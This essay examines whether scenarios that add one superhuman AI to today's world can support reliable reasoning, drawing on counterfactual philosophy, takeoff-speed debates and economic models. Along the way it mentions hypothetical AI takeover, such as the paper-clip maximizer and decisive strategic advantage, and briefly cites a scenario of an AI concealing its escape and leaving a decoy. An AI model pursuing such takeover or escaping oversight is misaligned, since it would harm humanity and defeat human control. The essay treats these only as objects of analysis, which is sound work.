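# Imagining one superhuman AI in an otherwise unchanged world: can such scenarios be reasoned about?

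## What these thought experiments assume and what the objection says

Arguments about advanced AI often rely on a thought experiment in which the writer adds one very capable AI to today's world and works out what would happen next. In a simple version, one company has an AI tomorrow that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, and nothing else has changed. The question is whether that company would control the economy within a year.

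The best-known scenario of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells it, a superintelligence gets the simple task of making as many paper clips as possible. It is far smarter than all of humanity combined, so humanity fails to stop it, and it turns the observable universe into paper clips. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) credits an older story to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In that story, an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into a computer to solve it. These short versions include no rival AIs, regulators or electricity costs.

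Each of these thought experiments is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen if something untrue were true. The objection is that a superhuman AI would change the economy, the law, social life and the other AIs so much that "the world as it is" would no longer exist to reason about.

### The parts of a scenario

The company example has four parts. The *antecedent* is the supposition that one company has the AI. The *background* is everything the writer leaves unchanged when adding the antecedent, such as today's prices, statutes and rival laboratories. Here the writer makes the *unchanged-world assumption*, which is that everything except the superhuman AI stays as it is. The third part is a rule for how the world changes from one step to the next, and the fourth is a question, here whether the company controls the economy within a year.

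Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, borrow a similar scheme from the philosopher James Robert Brown. The thinker puts forward a proposition, imagines a situation, performs an operation in it to see what happens, and draws a conclusion. In AI scenarios, the operation is usually the part writers leave unstated, and it alone can determine the answer.

The same AI in the same starting world can lead to different outcomes, depending on the rule assumed for who gains control. If the smartest party gains an ever larger share of control, the company (or its AI) wins, and only the speed is in doubt. Katja Grace (2022) argues for a different rule in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She says people are powerful mostly because they draw on what a whole society has learned and built, and how much they can draw depends on their money, rights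 and position. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people alive. Under this rule, an AI somewhat better than the best human does impressive work and its owners sell the work, but nobody takes over anything within the year.

The AI that a scenario assumes must be specified just as carefully. Grace uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, while Bostrom's paper-clip maker outthinks humanity as a whole. Grace points out that the total amount of new thinking matters too. AI systems that together slightly exceed von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, but systems that together match a million present-day civilizations probably can. The company example specifies how capable the AI is but not whether the company can run one copy or ten million.

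Humans also become more capable as their tools improve. In Grace's example, an AI that makes art would be much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who has AI tools of her own. And at some tasks, a machine can do little better than the best humans. For example, no machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe.

Real systems show why a writer has to name the tasks. By late 2026 AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Yet Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the best published result. The index is a set of 240 real freelance commissions, from 3D modelling to data analysis, which took human professionals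 a median of 11.5 hours each, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. So "superhuman AI", with no task attached, could describe a model that is formidable at mathematics but fails more than half of these freelance commissions.

The gap may not last, since the top score was 2.5% in October 2025. But when abilities arrive one after another, the earlier ones will have changed the world by the time the last one arrives.

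### The objection, premise by premise

The objection has no standard version. One of the more direct statements of it is *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about plans to help animals in an age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever a person can do. The post criticizes people who expect AGI to speed up work on cultivated meat but leave the rest of the world much as it was. It argues that even if AI stalled at the level of a person in the 99th percentile, unemployment would approach 100%, and the political, economic and social setting in which those plans make sense would probably disappear.

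Written out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. The AI changes other facts.
2. Those changes cause more changes.
3. The answer to the scenario's question depends on those changes.
4. No reliable theory predicts them.

Therefore the scenario yields no trustworthy answer.

The first two premises are true, but they prove very little because they hold for almost any counterfactual. If the bakery on the corner had stayed shut this morning, its customers would have gone elsewhere, one of them would have missed a bus, and the effects would have kept spreading. We can still tell that the bakery would have sold no bread.

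AI's effects are already spreading. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that clients now ask for AI in more kinds of projects. The commissions in the Remote Labor Index came from freelancers on Upwork, so even a test of what AI can do in the economy uses a fixed set of jobs while AI is changing that kind of work.

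That leaves the weight on the claims that the answer depends on the changes and that no theory predicts them.

Changes in the rest of the world affect the answers to some questions but not others. In the company example, prosecutors would surely win more cases if only the prosecution could hire the AI. But Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors meeting superb virtual defence attorneys, after which "everything is as it was". The answer therefore depends on whether the defence can hire the AI too. By contrast, whether the AI could beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe doesn't depend on any upheaval in the courts or the labour market.

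The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, supplies a fuller case. He grants some of the strongest assumptions of writers on AI risk, including a superintelligence that wants to acquire things and does not share human goals, and then changes its circumstances:

- If humans can flee to rival superintelligences, competition for them restrains how much each one takes.
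- If one superintelligence has a monopoly, it has a stake in everything humans produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat who taxes his subjects and keeps them alive.
- If it has no long-term stake, humans can still threaten to withhold future output, and it does better to trade on credit than to steal.

Human welfare falls from each case to the next, though the superintelligence doesn't take everything in any of them. The exercise is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on whether its economics is sound, but it shows how much the background can matter. In the company example nobody else has such an AI, so assuming an otherwise unchanged world rules out the mildest of Thompson's outcomes from the start.

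The claim that no reliable theory predicts the changes is the boldest of the four, and people who rely on it often do not quite believe it. The forum post about animals, for example, confidently predicts near-total unemployment in the transformed world. Someone who thought nothing could be foreseen would have no view on jobs either. A theory also only has to get right the few changes that affect the answer, and sometimes only their direction, rather than forecast every statute and price.

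If the premise holds in full, it undermines optimistic predictions as much as pessimistic ones. Thompson's scenario of a restrained autocrat is then no more credible than Bostrom's paper clip scenario, and we can't conclude from our ignorance that things will probably be fine.

### Predicting, isolating a cause, showing a possibility

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) seems to contradict itself. Its conclusion states that the consequences of superintelligence have "little predictability", then uses a thought experiment to argue that nobody would be immune to the threat, including the economically powerful. These statements are compatible only if the thought experiment has a purpose other than prediction, of which there are at least two.

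One purpose of these scenarios is to isolate a cause. Thompson keeps the superintelligence's acquisitiveness fixed, varies its rivals and its time horizon, and looks at what each variation does. He holds things fixed deliberately, as in a laboratory experiment, to find what one factor contributes. Ajmani and colleagues describe thought experiments in general this way. Once the author has set up the hypothetical, they write, "there is no world-building, only deducing", and it does not matter whether anyone could make the situation happen.

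The other use is to show that something is possible. The paper-clip story is a counterexample to the belief that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless. One coherent case is enough for that, however improbable. The objection can still apply, but the critic has to show that the case is incoherent, or that the danger exists only because the writer held the rest of the world fixed. If a lone superhuman AI could never exist among ordinary ones, the story shows only what is possible in some other world.

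Both uses share a failing that has little to do with the background. Ajmani and colleagues illustrate it with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write fluent answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle meant this to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. If the person is instead asked for the *n*th digit of pi, the argument fails because there is nothing to understand, and the conclusion that person and computer are alike becomes trivial. Some AI scenarios come close to this. A writer who starts with a machine far smarter than humanity combined, and then asks whether humanity can outwit it, has already assumed most of the answer.

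The objection is strongest when these scenarios are used to make predictions. Predicting what happens in the year after the company gets its AI requires knowing how legislators, workers, customers and rival firms would react, and those are facts about people. Ajmani and colleagues hold that a thought experiment cannot replace an interview study, because imagining what people would think is not a way of finding out. They follow the philosopher John Norton, who holds that a thought experiment is an argument that brings out hidden consequences of what we already know. Brown holds that thought experiments have the same power to produce knowledge as physical ones. Even on his view, someone would have to explain how a person could imagine a legislature accurately enough to predict its reaction.

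### Past counterfactuals and forecasts with an "if"

"If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, there would have been no war in 1914" is a counterfactual about the past. The background is on record, the antecedent contradicts that record, and nobody will ever observe the outcome. "If a company builds an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, it will control the economy within a year" is a *conditional forecast*, which gives a probability for one event given that another happens. Its antecedent contradicts no known fact, its background is still unknown, and if the antecedent comes true, we can check the claim against what happens.

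Most AI scenarios are meant as conditional forecasts of what will happen when such systems arrive. The company example, with its "tomorrow" and "this morning", is instead worded as a counterfactual about the present. Much of the trouble comes from treating an answer to the counterfactual as a forecast.

A little probability makes the difference exact. Let S be the arrival of the superhuman AI, T the company's takeover of the economy, and *b* any of the backgrounds in which S might happen. Then

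P(T | S) = Σ P(T | S, *b*) × P(*b* | S), summed over all backgrounds *b*.

The unchanged-world scenario estimates one term, P(T | S, today's background). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 60% chance in today's world and a 10% chance in a world where rivals have AIs nearly as good. Suppose also that, given S, today's background has a probability of 5% and the world with strong rivals has a probability of 95%. The forecast is then 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%, so taking the 60% as the forecast would overstate the risk by a factor of nearly five. The premise that the answer depends on the changes means that the 60% and the 10% differ. If they were equal, the forecast would not depend on the weights. The premise that no theory predicts the changes means that nobody knows the 5% probability of today's background or the 10% chance of a takeover in the world with strong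 rivals.

Some critics ask for conditional forecasts to be tested now, because such forecasts can fail a test. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines the disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a specific scenario in which an AI conceals its escape and leaves a decoy behind. It concludes that this is partly "a dispute about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". Andreessen's complaint differs from the objection about the background, because a scenario can be specific enough to test and still assume a world that will no longer exist when the AI arrives.

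How likely today's background is, given S, depends largely on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoff is called "fast" or "slow" according to how much the world changes before it ends. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a fast takeoff as a single key insight that carries AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress between. In a slow one, early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones a lot. The researcher Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before AGI arrives. His proposed test, quoted in the same blog's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the end of that four-year period, the economy would already differ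 substantially from today's.

The company example describes a takeoff that happens overnight. Some writers deliberately keep today's world in their scenarios, as Holden Karnofsky does in the method he calls nearcasting, and they can do so without believing that AI will arrive this way. Anyone who offers the example as a forecast is assuming either that takeoff will be fast or that the answer doesn't depend on takeoff speed. The first assumption is not absurd, since even Christiano, the leading defender of the slow view, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

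## How a counterfactual decides what else must change

No scenario can keep every fact about today's world. If a company has an AI tomorrow that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, then it is no longer true that nobody has such an AI, and other facts must change too. Anyone who reasons from "the world as it is" therefore needs a rule for which facts stay the same. Philosophers have been looking for that rule since the 1940s.

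### Goodman's match

Nelson Goodman set out the difficulty in "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947). A dry, well-made match sits in a room full of air. Nobody strikes it, and it does not light. Most people would accept that if somebody had struck it, it would have lit. They infer this by adding the striking to some facts about the scene (the match was dry, there was oxygen) and applying a law of nature, that dry matches light when struck in oxygen.

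But it is also true that the match did not light. If we keep that fact and drop the assumption that the match was dry, the same law implies that the match would have been damp if somebody had struck it. Both arguments start from true facts and are logically valid, and Goodman wanted to know why the second is absurd.

His answer was that we may keep only the facts that are *cotenable* with the antecedent. A fact S is cotenable with an antecedent A if it is not the case that S would be false if A were true. We may therefore keep the fact that the match was dry, because striking a match doesn't wet it, but not the fact that it stayed unlit. The trouble is that this test is itself a counterfactual. To know whether the match would still have been dry if struck, we need to know which facts to keep when we ask that question, and so on without end. Goodman recognized this circularity but found no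 way to avoid it.

The company example has the same structure. Suppose that today the leading laboratories' models are about equally good and no rival has an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. Once the company has such an AI, these can't both stay true. If we drop the parity, the company starts the year as the only one with such an AI. If we keep it, every leading laboratory has one and the company is one competitor among several. A writer can build the monopoly into the antecedent by specifying that exactly one company has the AI. But the question covers the whole year, and this settles only who has the AI tomorrow morning, not who has it three months later.

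In Goodman's terms, the objection is that much of today's world is not cotenable with the AI, meaning that it would not stay the same if the AI existed. This objection also relies on counterfactual claims, such as that rivals would catch up or workers would lose their jobs, and those claims need the same kind of support as the ones they replace.

### The closest world

Later philosophers tried to escape the circle by comparing whole worlds. Alan Hájek traces this idea to a remark Frank Ramsey made in the 1920s (*Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, 2025). Ramsey said that two people who argue about "if *p*, will *q*?" add *p* hypothetically to what they know and argue about *q* on that basis. Robert Stalnaker (1968) added that they must adjust their other beliefs to stay consistent. He then turned this method for deciding whether to believe a conditional into a condition for its truth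 by replacing the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been.

David Lewis's version, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), became the standard one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C. In symbols, with *w* for our world and □→ for the counterfactual:

A □→ C is true at *w* if and only if some (A ∧ C)-world is closer to *w* than every (A ∧ ¬C)-world.

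"Closer" means more similar overall. Lewis added that if A is impossible, the counterfactual is true by default, whatever C is. So if a lone superhuman AI could not exist in any possible world, it would be true both that its owner would control the economy within a year and that its owner would go bankrupt.

Lewis's logic also invalidates a pattern of argument that is natural in multi-step scenarios: if A would lead to B, and B would lead to C, then A would lead to C. Stalnaker's counterexample concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Had Hoover been born in Russia, he would have grown up to be a Communist. Had he been a Communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor. The second premise is true because in the closest worlds where Hoover is a Communist, he is still an American running the FBI, which he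 wouldn't be if he had been born in Russia.

Compare an argument about the company. If it had the AI, it would earn a trillion dollars in a year. If it earned a trillion dollars in a year, it would buy its competitors. The second claim may be true of the closest worlds with such profits, where the company has simply had an astonishing run of sales and its competitors' owners are happy to take the money. Owners who know what the AI can do might refuse to sell at any price. The valid form of the argument needs a stronger second premise:

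A □→ B, and (A ∧ B) □→ C; therefore A □→ C.

Each step in a scenario has to hold in a world that already contains all the earlier steps. Much of what critics dislike in AI scenarios comes from steps that don't meet this requirement, and a writer can fix those steps one at a time without giving up the scenario.

### Nixon's button

Lewis's condition replaces Goodman's circle with a question about similarity, but in 1975 Kit Fine showed that using an ordinary notion of similarity can lead to a badly wrong answer. If President Nixon had pressed the button that launches America's nuclear missiles, there would surely have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a fault in the wire stops the signal resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does. If closeness is ordinary resemblance, Lewis's theory implies that there would have been no war.

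Lewis replied in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979) that the relevant similarity is not the kind we judge at a glance. He ranked what counts, in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread, diverse violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which every particular fact matches ours perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local, simple violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity of particular facts counts for little or nothing.

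In one candidate world, history matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon is due to press the button. Then a few neurons in his brain fire that would not have fired under our laws, he presses the button, and events follow our laws from there to war. Lewis called this kind of local breach a *small miracle*. In a rival world, a second small miracle cuts the signal in the wire. No war follows, but the later history still doesn't match ours perfectly, because Nixon remembers pressing the button, his fingerprint is on it, and a tape has recorded the click. The second miracle achieves only approximate similarity, which counts for almost nothing, so the world with the war is closer to ours. Removing every trace would take a big miracle, made up of countless alterations of different kinds, which Lewis's first rule excludes.

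A simpler repair is to ban miracles altogether, and *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out that this would solve the problem of the faulty wire. But if the laws are deterministic, a world that obeys them and differs from ours when Nixon presses the button must also differ from ours at every earlier time, back to the beginning of the universe. Lewis accepted a small miracle to avoid this.

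Lewis's ranking therefore treats past and future differently. The imagined world's past matches ours until shortly before the antecedent, and after the antecedent only the laws keep that world similar to ours. *Backtracking*, which means changing the imagined world's past to explain how the antecedent came about, is usually wrong. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, explains that on Lewis's view counterfactuals that run backward in time are usually false, while plenty that run forward are true, such as "If I dropped this glass now, it would hit the ground."

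In the company example, Lewis's theory therefore supports starting from today's world if adding the AI requires only a small change to it. The theory does not support keeping that world fixed over the following year. A writer who holds wages, statutes and rival laboratories steady for twelve months because that is "closer to reality" repeats the mistake in Fine's example. They can be held steady only if the causes at work would leave them that way.

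Hájek has a sharper version of Fine's case. Someone connects a coin to a doomsday machine that destroys the world if the coin lands tails and does nothing if it lands heads, but nobody ever tosses the coin. A world where it lands heads is more like ours, so a similarity theory seems to imply that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, even though the outcome is a matter of chance. Lewis can answer that approximate similarity counts for nothing. Hájek thinks "similarity" then no longer has its ordinary meaning, so the theory loses the intuition that made it attractive.

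Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, disputes whether Lewis's ranking keeps the past fixed. He considers a cook who cracks an egg into a hot pan. If we run the laws of physics backward from the cooked egg, the raw egg returns to its shell only if every molecule has exactly the right position and speed. If we disturb a few molecules, the backward history contains no cracking at all. So one small miracle after the cooking gives a world where nobody cracked the egg, yet everything later matches our world perfectly. Lewis's weights put that world at least as close to ours as the intended one, where the past matches ours until shortly before the egg would have been cracked. This damages Lewis's explanation more than the practice it was meant to explain, because people still hold the past fixed when they reason about what would have happened.

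### Could such an AI arrive by a small miracle?

A change in a few neurons would be enough to make Nixon press the button, because the button, the missiles and the warheads were already in place. Whether an equally small change could give the company its AI also depends on what is already in place.

If a fast takeoff requires only one idea that we don't already have, the miracle can be tiny. A researcher in the right laboratory thinks of the idea, and a machine that was going to train an ordinary model trains the superhuman one instead. The imagined history matches ours until perhaps a few weeks ago, so today's world is the right place to start.

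If there is no single missing idea, a writer might have the finished model appear on the company's disks overnight. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits. If half of them already had the right value by chance, about eight trillion would have to flip. Lewis thought of a big miracle as many small ones of different kinds put together. These flips are very many, but they are all alike and all in one building, so his definition doesn't clearly settle whether they make up a big miracle. The model's unexplained appearance would also affect the answer, because the company's staff would have no record of training it, no tests of it and no plan for selling it, and they might reasonably suspect sabotage.

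If the AI needs more chips, power stations and trained staff than anyone has today, its overnight arrival would take a big miracle. Lewis's ranking then favours backtracking, because it puts avoiding big miracles ahead of matching the past. The closest world with the AI parted from ours some years ago through a small change, such as a decision to build data centres sooner. Rival firms, workers and legislatures in that world have lived through those years too. Historians and political scientists also prefer to rewrite as little of the past as they can, so they would face the same choice between an abrupt change and a longer rewrite.

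On the third supposition, the world was already different before the AI arrived, so the unchanged-world assumption is false from the start. Critics usually object instead that the AI would transform the world after it arrived. Which supposition is right depends on whether weaker systems must come first, a dispute that no theory of counterfactuals can settle.

The conditional forecast raises a further difficulty, because a forecaster can't assume that a miracle brings the AI about. Hájek gives "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, then somebody else would have" as an example of a plainly false counterfactual. But "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true. In the second sentence we imagine *learning* that Oswald was innocent, and since we know that Kennedy was shot, we infer another gunman. A forecaster who asks what will happen if a company announces such an AI tomorrow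 should reason in the same way. They should infer from the announcement that the company had been hiding years of work, or that the technique was easier than anybody thought. If it was easier, the company's rivals will probably find it soon. So a forecaster ought to backtrack, revising their view of the past to explain the announcement, and someone who simply adds the AI to an unchanged past is answering a different question.

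### Elster's dilemma

However the AI gets into the scenario, working out what happens next requires a theory. Jon Elster described a problem with this in *Logic and Society* (1978), using the work of the economic historian Robert Fogel. Fogel had asked how the American economy would have grown without railways, and he suggested that engineers might then have developed the motor car sooner. Elster argued that Fogel needed a theory of invention to defend that suggestion. But a good theory of invention might also imply that a country with steam engines, iron and heavy goods to move was bound to get railways, which would rule out the scenario Fogel started from.

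Counterfactual reasoning uses a theory T, the background B that the scenario keeps, and the antecedent A to derive a consequence C. T, B and A must together imply C, and T and B must not imply that A is false. Otherwise T, B and A contradict one another, and every claim follows from them. A weak theory avoids this contradiction but may not imply C, and strengthening it until it does may introduce the contradiction.

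A theory of AI progress can fail to support this scenario either by ruling out the AI's sudden arrival or by leaving its consequences unpredictable. Suppose that capability rises smoothly with computing power and research effort, and that methods spread between laboratories within months. We can then predict that in the year after the AI arrives, rivals will copy it, prices will fall, and the lead will shrink. But under the same assumptions, no laboratory could go overnight from an ordinary model to one that beats everybody at everything. Suppose instead that progress comes from unpredictable breakthroughs. An overnight arrival is then possible, but we can't predict how long the lead would last, because a rival's breakthrough might come next week or in ten years.

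One way out is to make the theory probabilistic, so that it gives the antecedent a small chance and doesn't exclude it. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this costs. Say we are 90% confident in the smooth theory, which gives an overnight arrival a chance of 1 in 1,000, and 10% confident in the breakthrough theory, which gives it 1 in 10. If the AI then arrives overnight, Bayes's rule takes our confidence in the smooth theory down to

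(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

News of the AI discredits the theory of smooth progress that we had meant to use to predict the following year. A philosopher who brings in the AI by miracle can keep using that theory, because a miracle is no evidence against it, but a forecaster cannot.

Some questions allow a better way around Elster's dilemma. Thompson's economic analysis of superintelligence, for example, doesn't need to explain how the superintelligence was built. The theory that yields the consequence doesn't cover the antecedent, so it can't rule the antecedent out. A theory of costs and prices may be enough to tell us whether the company could undercut law firms on the price of a contract. But we need the theory of AI progress to work out whether it would still be the only company with such an AI in twelve months, and there Elster's dilemma applies in full. The scenario's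 question about control of the economy requires both theories.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

Goodman, Lewis and Elster all assumed that there is often a truth about what would have happened, even if the facts and laws that settle it are hard to find. Hájek disagrees, arguing in his draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False* that nearly all the counterfactuals people utter are false.

Hájek's argument from chance begins with a coin that nobody will ever toss. He holds that "If somebody tossed it, it would land heads" is false, because nothing determines how a chance process would turn out if it never takes place. The same holds for a heavily biased coin. Suppose that tails has a chance of one in a million, and that we say of each toss that it would land heads because the chance is so high. Then in a series of 100 million tosses, we must say that each would land heads, and so that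 all of them would. But the chance of all heads is only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it is very likely that at least one toss lands tails. By the same principle, we must then say that they would *not* all land heads, which is a contradiction. Hájek concludes that a high chance of an outcome never makes it true that the outcome would happen.

Chance is nearly everywhere, on his reading of quantum mechanics. A person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down. So if you were to jump, you *might* not come down, and therefore it is false that you *would*. Lewis himself treated "would" and "might" this way. With ◇→ for "might":

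A □→ C is equivalent to ¬(A ◇→ ¬C).

A second argument works even if the universe is deterministic. Most antecedents are imprecise, so they can be true in many ways. Hájek imagines a thin glass with one tiny tough spot on its base. He says "If something struck the glass, it would break" is false, because something might strike the tough spot. He compares it to "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", which stays false however many Italian cities we add, because Baghdad is still on the list. "One company has an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task" also covers many cases. The company might run ten copies or ten million, announce the AI or hide it, and belong to private shareholders or to a government.

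Several replies try to save ordinary counterfactuals:

- Contextualists say that "if I jumped, I would come down" is true in everyday talk, where nobody is considering quantum oddities, much as "all the beer is in the fridge" is true at a party although there is beer elsewhere in the world. Hájek answers that the party host can later insist that the remark about the beer was true when he made it. Someone who has learned about the quantum possibilities feels pressure to take the remark about jumping back.
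- Keith DeRose reads "it might not" as "for all I know, it would not". The two sentences can then both be true, though it is odd to assert them together. Hájek objects that on this view hardly anybody would be entitled to assert a counterfactual, and people assert them all day long.
- Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes basic facts about what would happen, which nothing more fundamental explains. There would then be a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if they exist, Stefánsson allows that they are unobservable, so they would be no use to anybody trying to predict what an AI company would do.

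The remaining replies use probability. On a popular view of ordinary "if" sentences, one's confidence in "if A, C" is the probability of C on the supposition of A. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, asks whether this view extends to counterfactuals, and holds that such sentences are neither true nor false, only more or less probable. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, holds that counterfactuals can be true and bases their truth on objective chance. Roughly, "if you struck the match, it would light" is true when the chance of its lighting, given that you strike it, is high enough, so rare exceptions don't make it false. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, criticizes both proposals. Against Edgington, he asks what the probability of a sentence could be, if not the probability that it is true. He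 also finds it surprising that conditionals should get special treatment.

This dispute matters less for scenarios than it may seem, because both sides accept the probabilistic version of the claim. Hájek grants that "if I were to jump, I would very probably come down" is true, or near enough, and he thinks this entitles people to say "I would come down". His 2025 article argues for replacing similarity with conditional chances altogether. So the claim worth defending about the company is a probability, P(C | A), whether or not the corresponding "would" claim is strictly true.

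Hájek's coin series is still a warning to anyone who writes scenarios. A story can be more likely wrong than right even if a careful person would assert every sentence in it. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 60%. At 90% per step, the chance is about 35%.

### Different in kind, or only harder?

Hájek's arguments count against "if I dropped this cup, it would fall" as well as every claim about AI, so they can't show that AI scenarios are specially defective. The two cases differ in how common the exceptions are. The cup would fail to fall in only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways it could be dropped, whereas most of the ways a company could come to have its AI may well involve close rivals or a government in charge. This difference is enormous but still one of degree, and adding detail to the antecedent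 reduces it.

The evidence sets the AI case apart from other counterfactuals. We have watched cups fall countless times, and we have some record of how parliaments treat new industries. Nobody has a record of what happens after one firm acquires a machine that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, so P(C | A) must come from theory, and Elster's dilemma makes that difficult. If human choice is also a problem, it is one for counterfactuals about Kennedy as much as for those about AI, because elections and wars depend on free acts too. Hájek suggests that such acts may have no chance at all, in which case there would be no probability of a legislature's banning the AI to estimate.

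The claims Hájek accepts suggest how much we can still learn from a scenario. He counts it as true that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have. He gives as another example that if Einstein had not found the theory of relativity, it is fairly likely that somebody else eventually would have. The company's AI is surely more like relativity than like *Hamlet*, since several laboratories are working toward the same thing with similar methods, so we have reason to expect rivals even though we can't say when they would arrive. Hájek also allows comparisons, such as that Al Gore would have improved his chances of winning the 2000 election by campaigning harder in Florida. Similarly, we can have good reasons to think that sole possession of the AI would raise a company's chance of controlling the economy without knowing whether that chance would be 2% or 60%.

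## Whether one AI can be superhuman while all others stay ordinary

In the company example, every AI except the company's is only as good as today's. This is logically possible, but whoever built the company's AI probably built a slightly worse one first, while competing with other laboratories to develop similar systems. The example leaves out both the company's earlier systems and the ones its rivals would build next.

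The economist Robin Hanson has a similar complaint about *Black Mirror*, a science-fiction series that often features brain emulations, or software copies of people's brains. In one episode, fans can buy an emulation of a singer and chat with it, while the rest of the world is mostly familiar. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said this doesn't make much sense, because emulations would disrupt society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or even the farming revolution.

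### The AI that comes just before

In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano argues that weaker AI will transform the world before extremely capable AI arrives. He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so an extremely capable AI will have a slightly less capable predecessor, which would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

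Investors have a reason to fund weaker AIs before more powerful ones. Suppose a laboratory can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of "absurd profits".

This affects any claim about a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Christiano thought that even a crude forerunner of AGI would almost certainly give its owner such an advantage in the world of 2018. But if he is right about precursors, others will have systems nearly as good by the time anyone builds one. A writer who adds a future AI to today's world can therefore create a decisive advantage by leaving out the rivals' progress.

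In Christiano's test, world output has to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year.

Smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee the test result that Christiano expects. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows why with a model in which AI can do any work that humans do, so total output is AI output plus human output. In the table, human output stays at 1, leaving out its growth, and AI output triples every year.

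| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as humans and total output had risen by only 12.5%. That takeoff would count as fast, even though AI output had grown smoothly.

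*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against using economic growth as a proxy here at all, because AI could put the future beyond human control before it much affects growth.

### Many small advances or one large one

Hanson too expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to happen across the world and not inside one system. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he explains that one project could jump far ahead of the others if progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that it came in a few large advances. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, each of which puts a team only slightly ahead. Hanson thinks the same is true of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that even an insect's intelligence is largely an ability to do many small things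 robustly in complicated environments.

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program taught itself the board game Go without human knowledge of how to play well, and it soon surpassed the earlier programs that had used such knowledge. Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

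Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations has the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research were lumpier than other fields, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations, and Hanson expected that they did not. He acknowledged that if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its absolute size, the distribution will look the same however lumpy the field is. The test also misses advances that laboratories keep secret, since these collect no citations.

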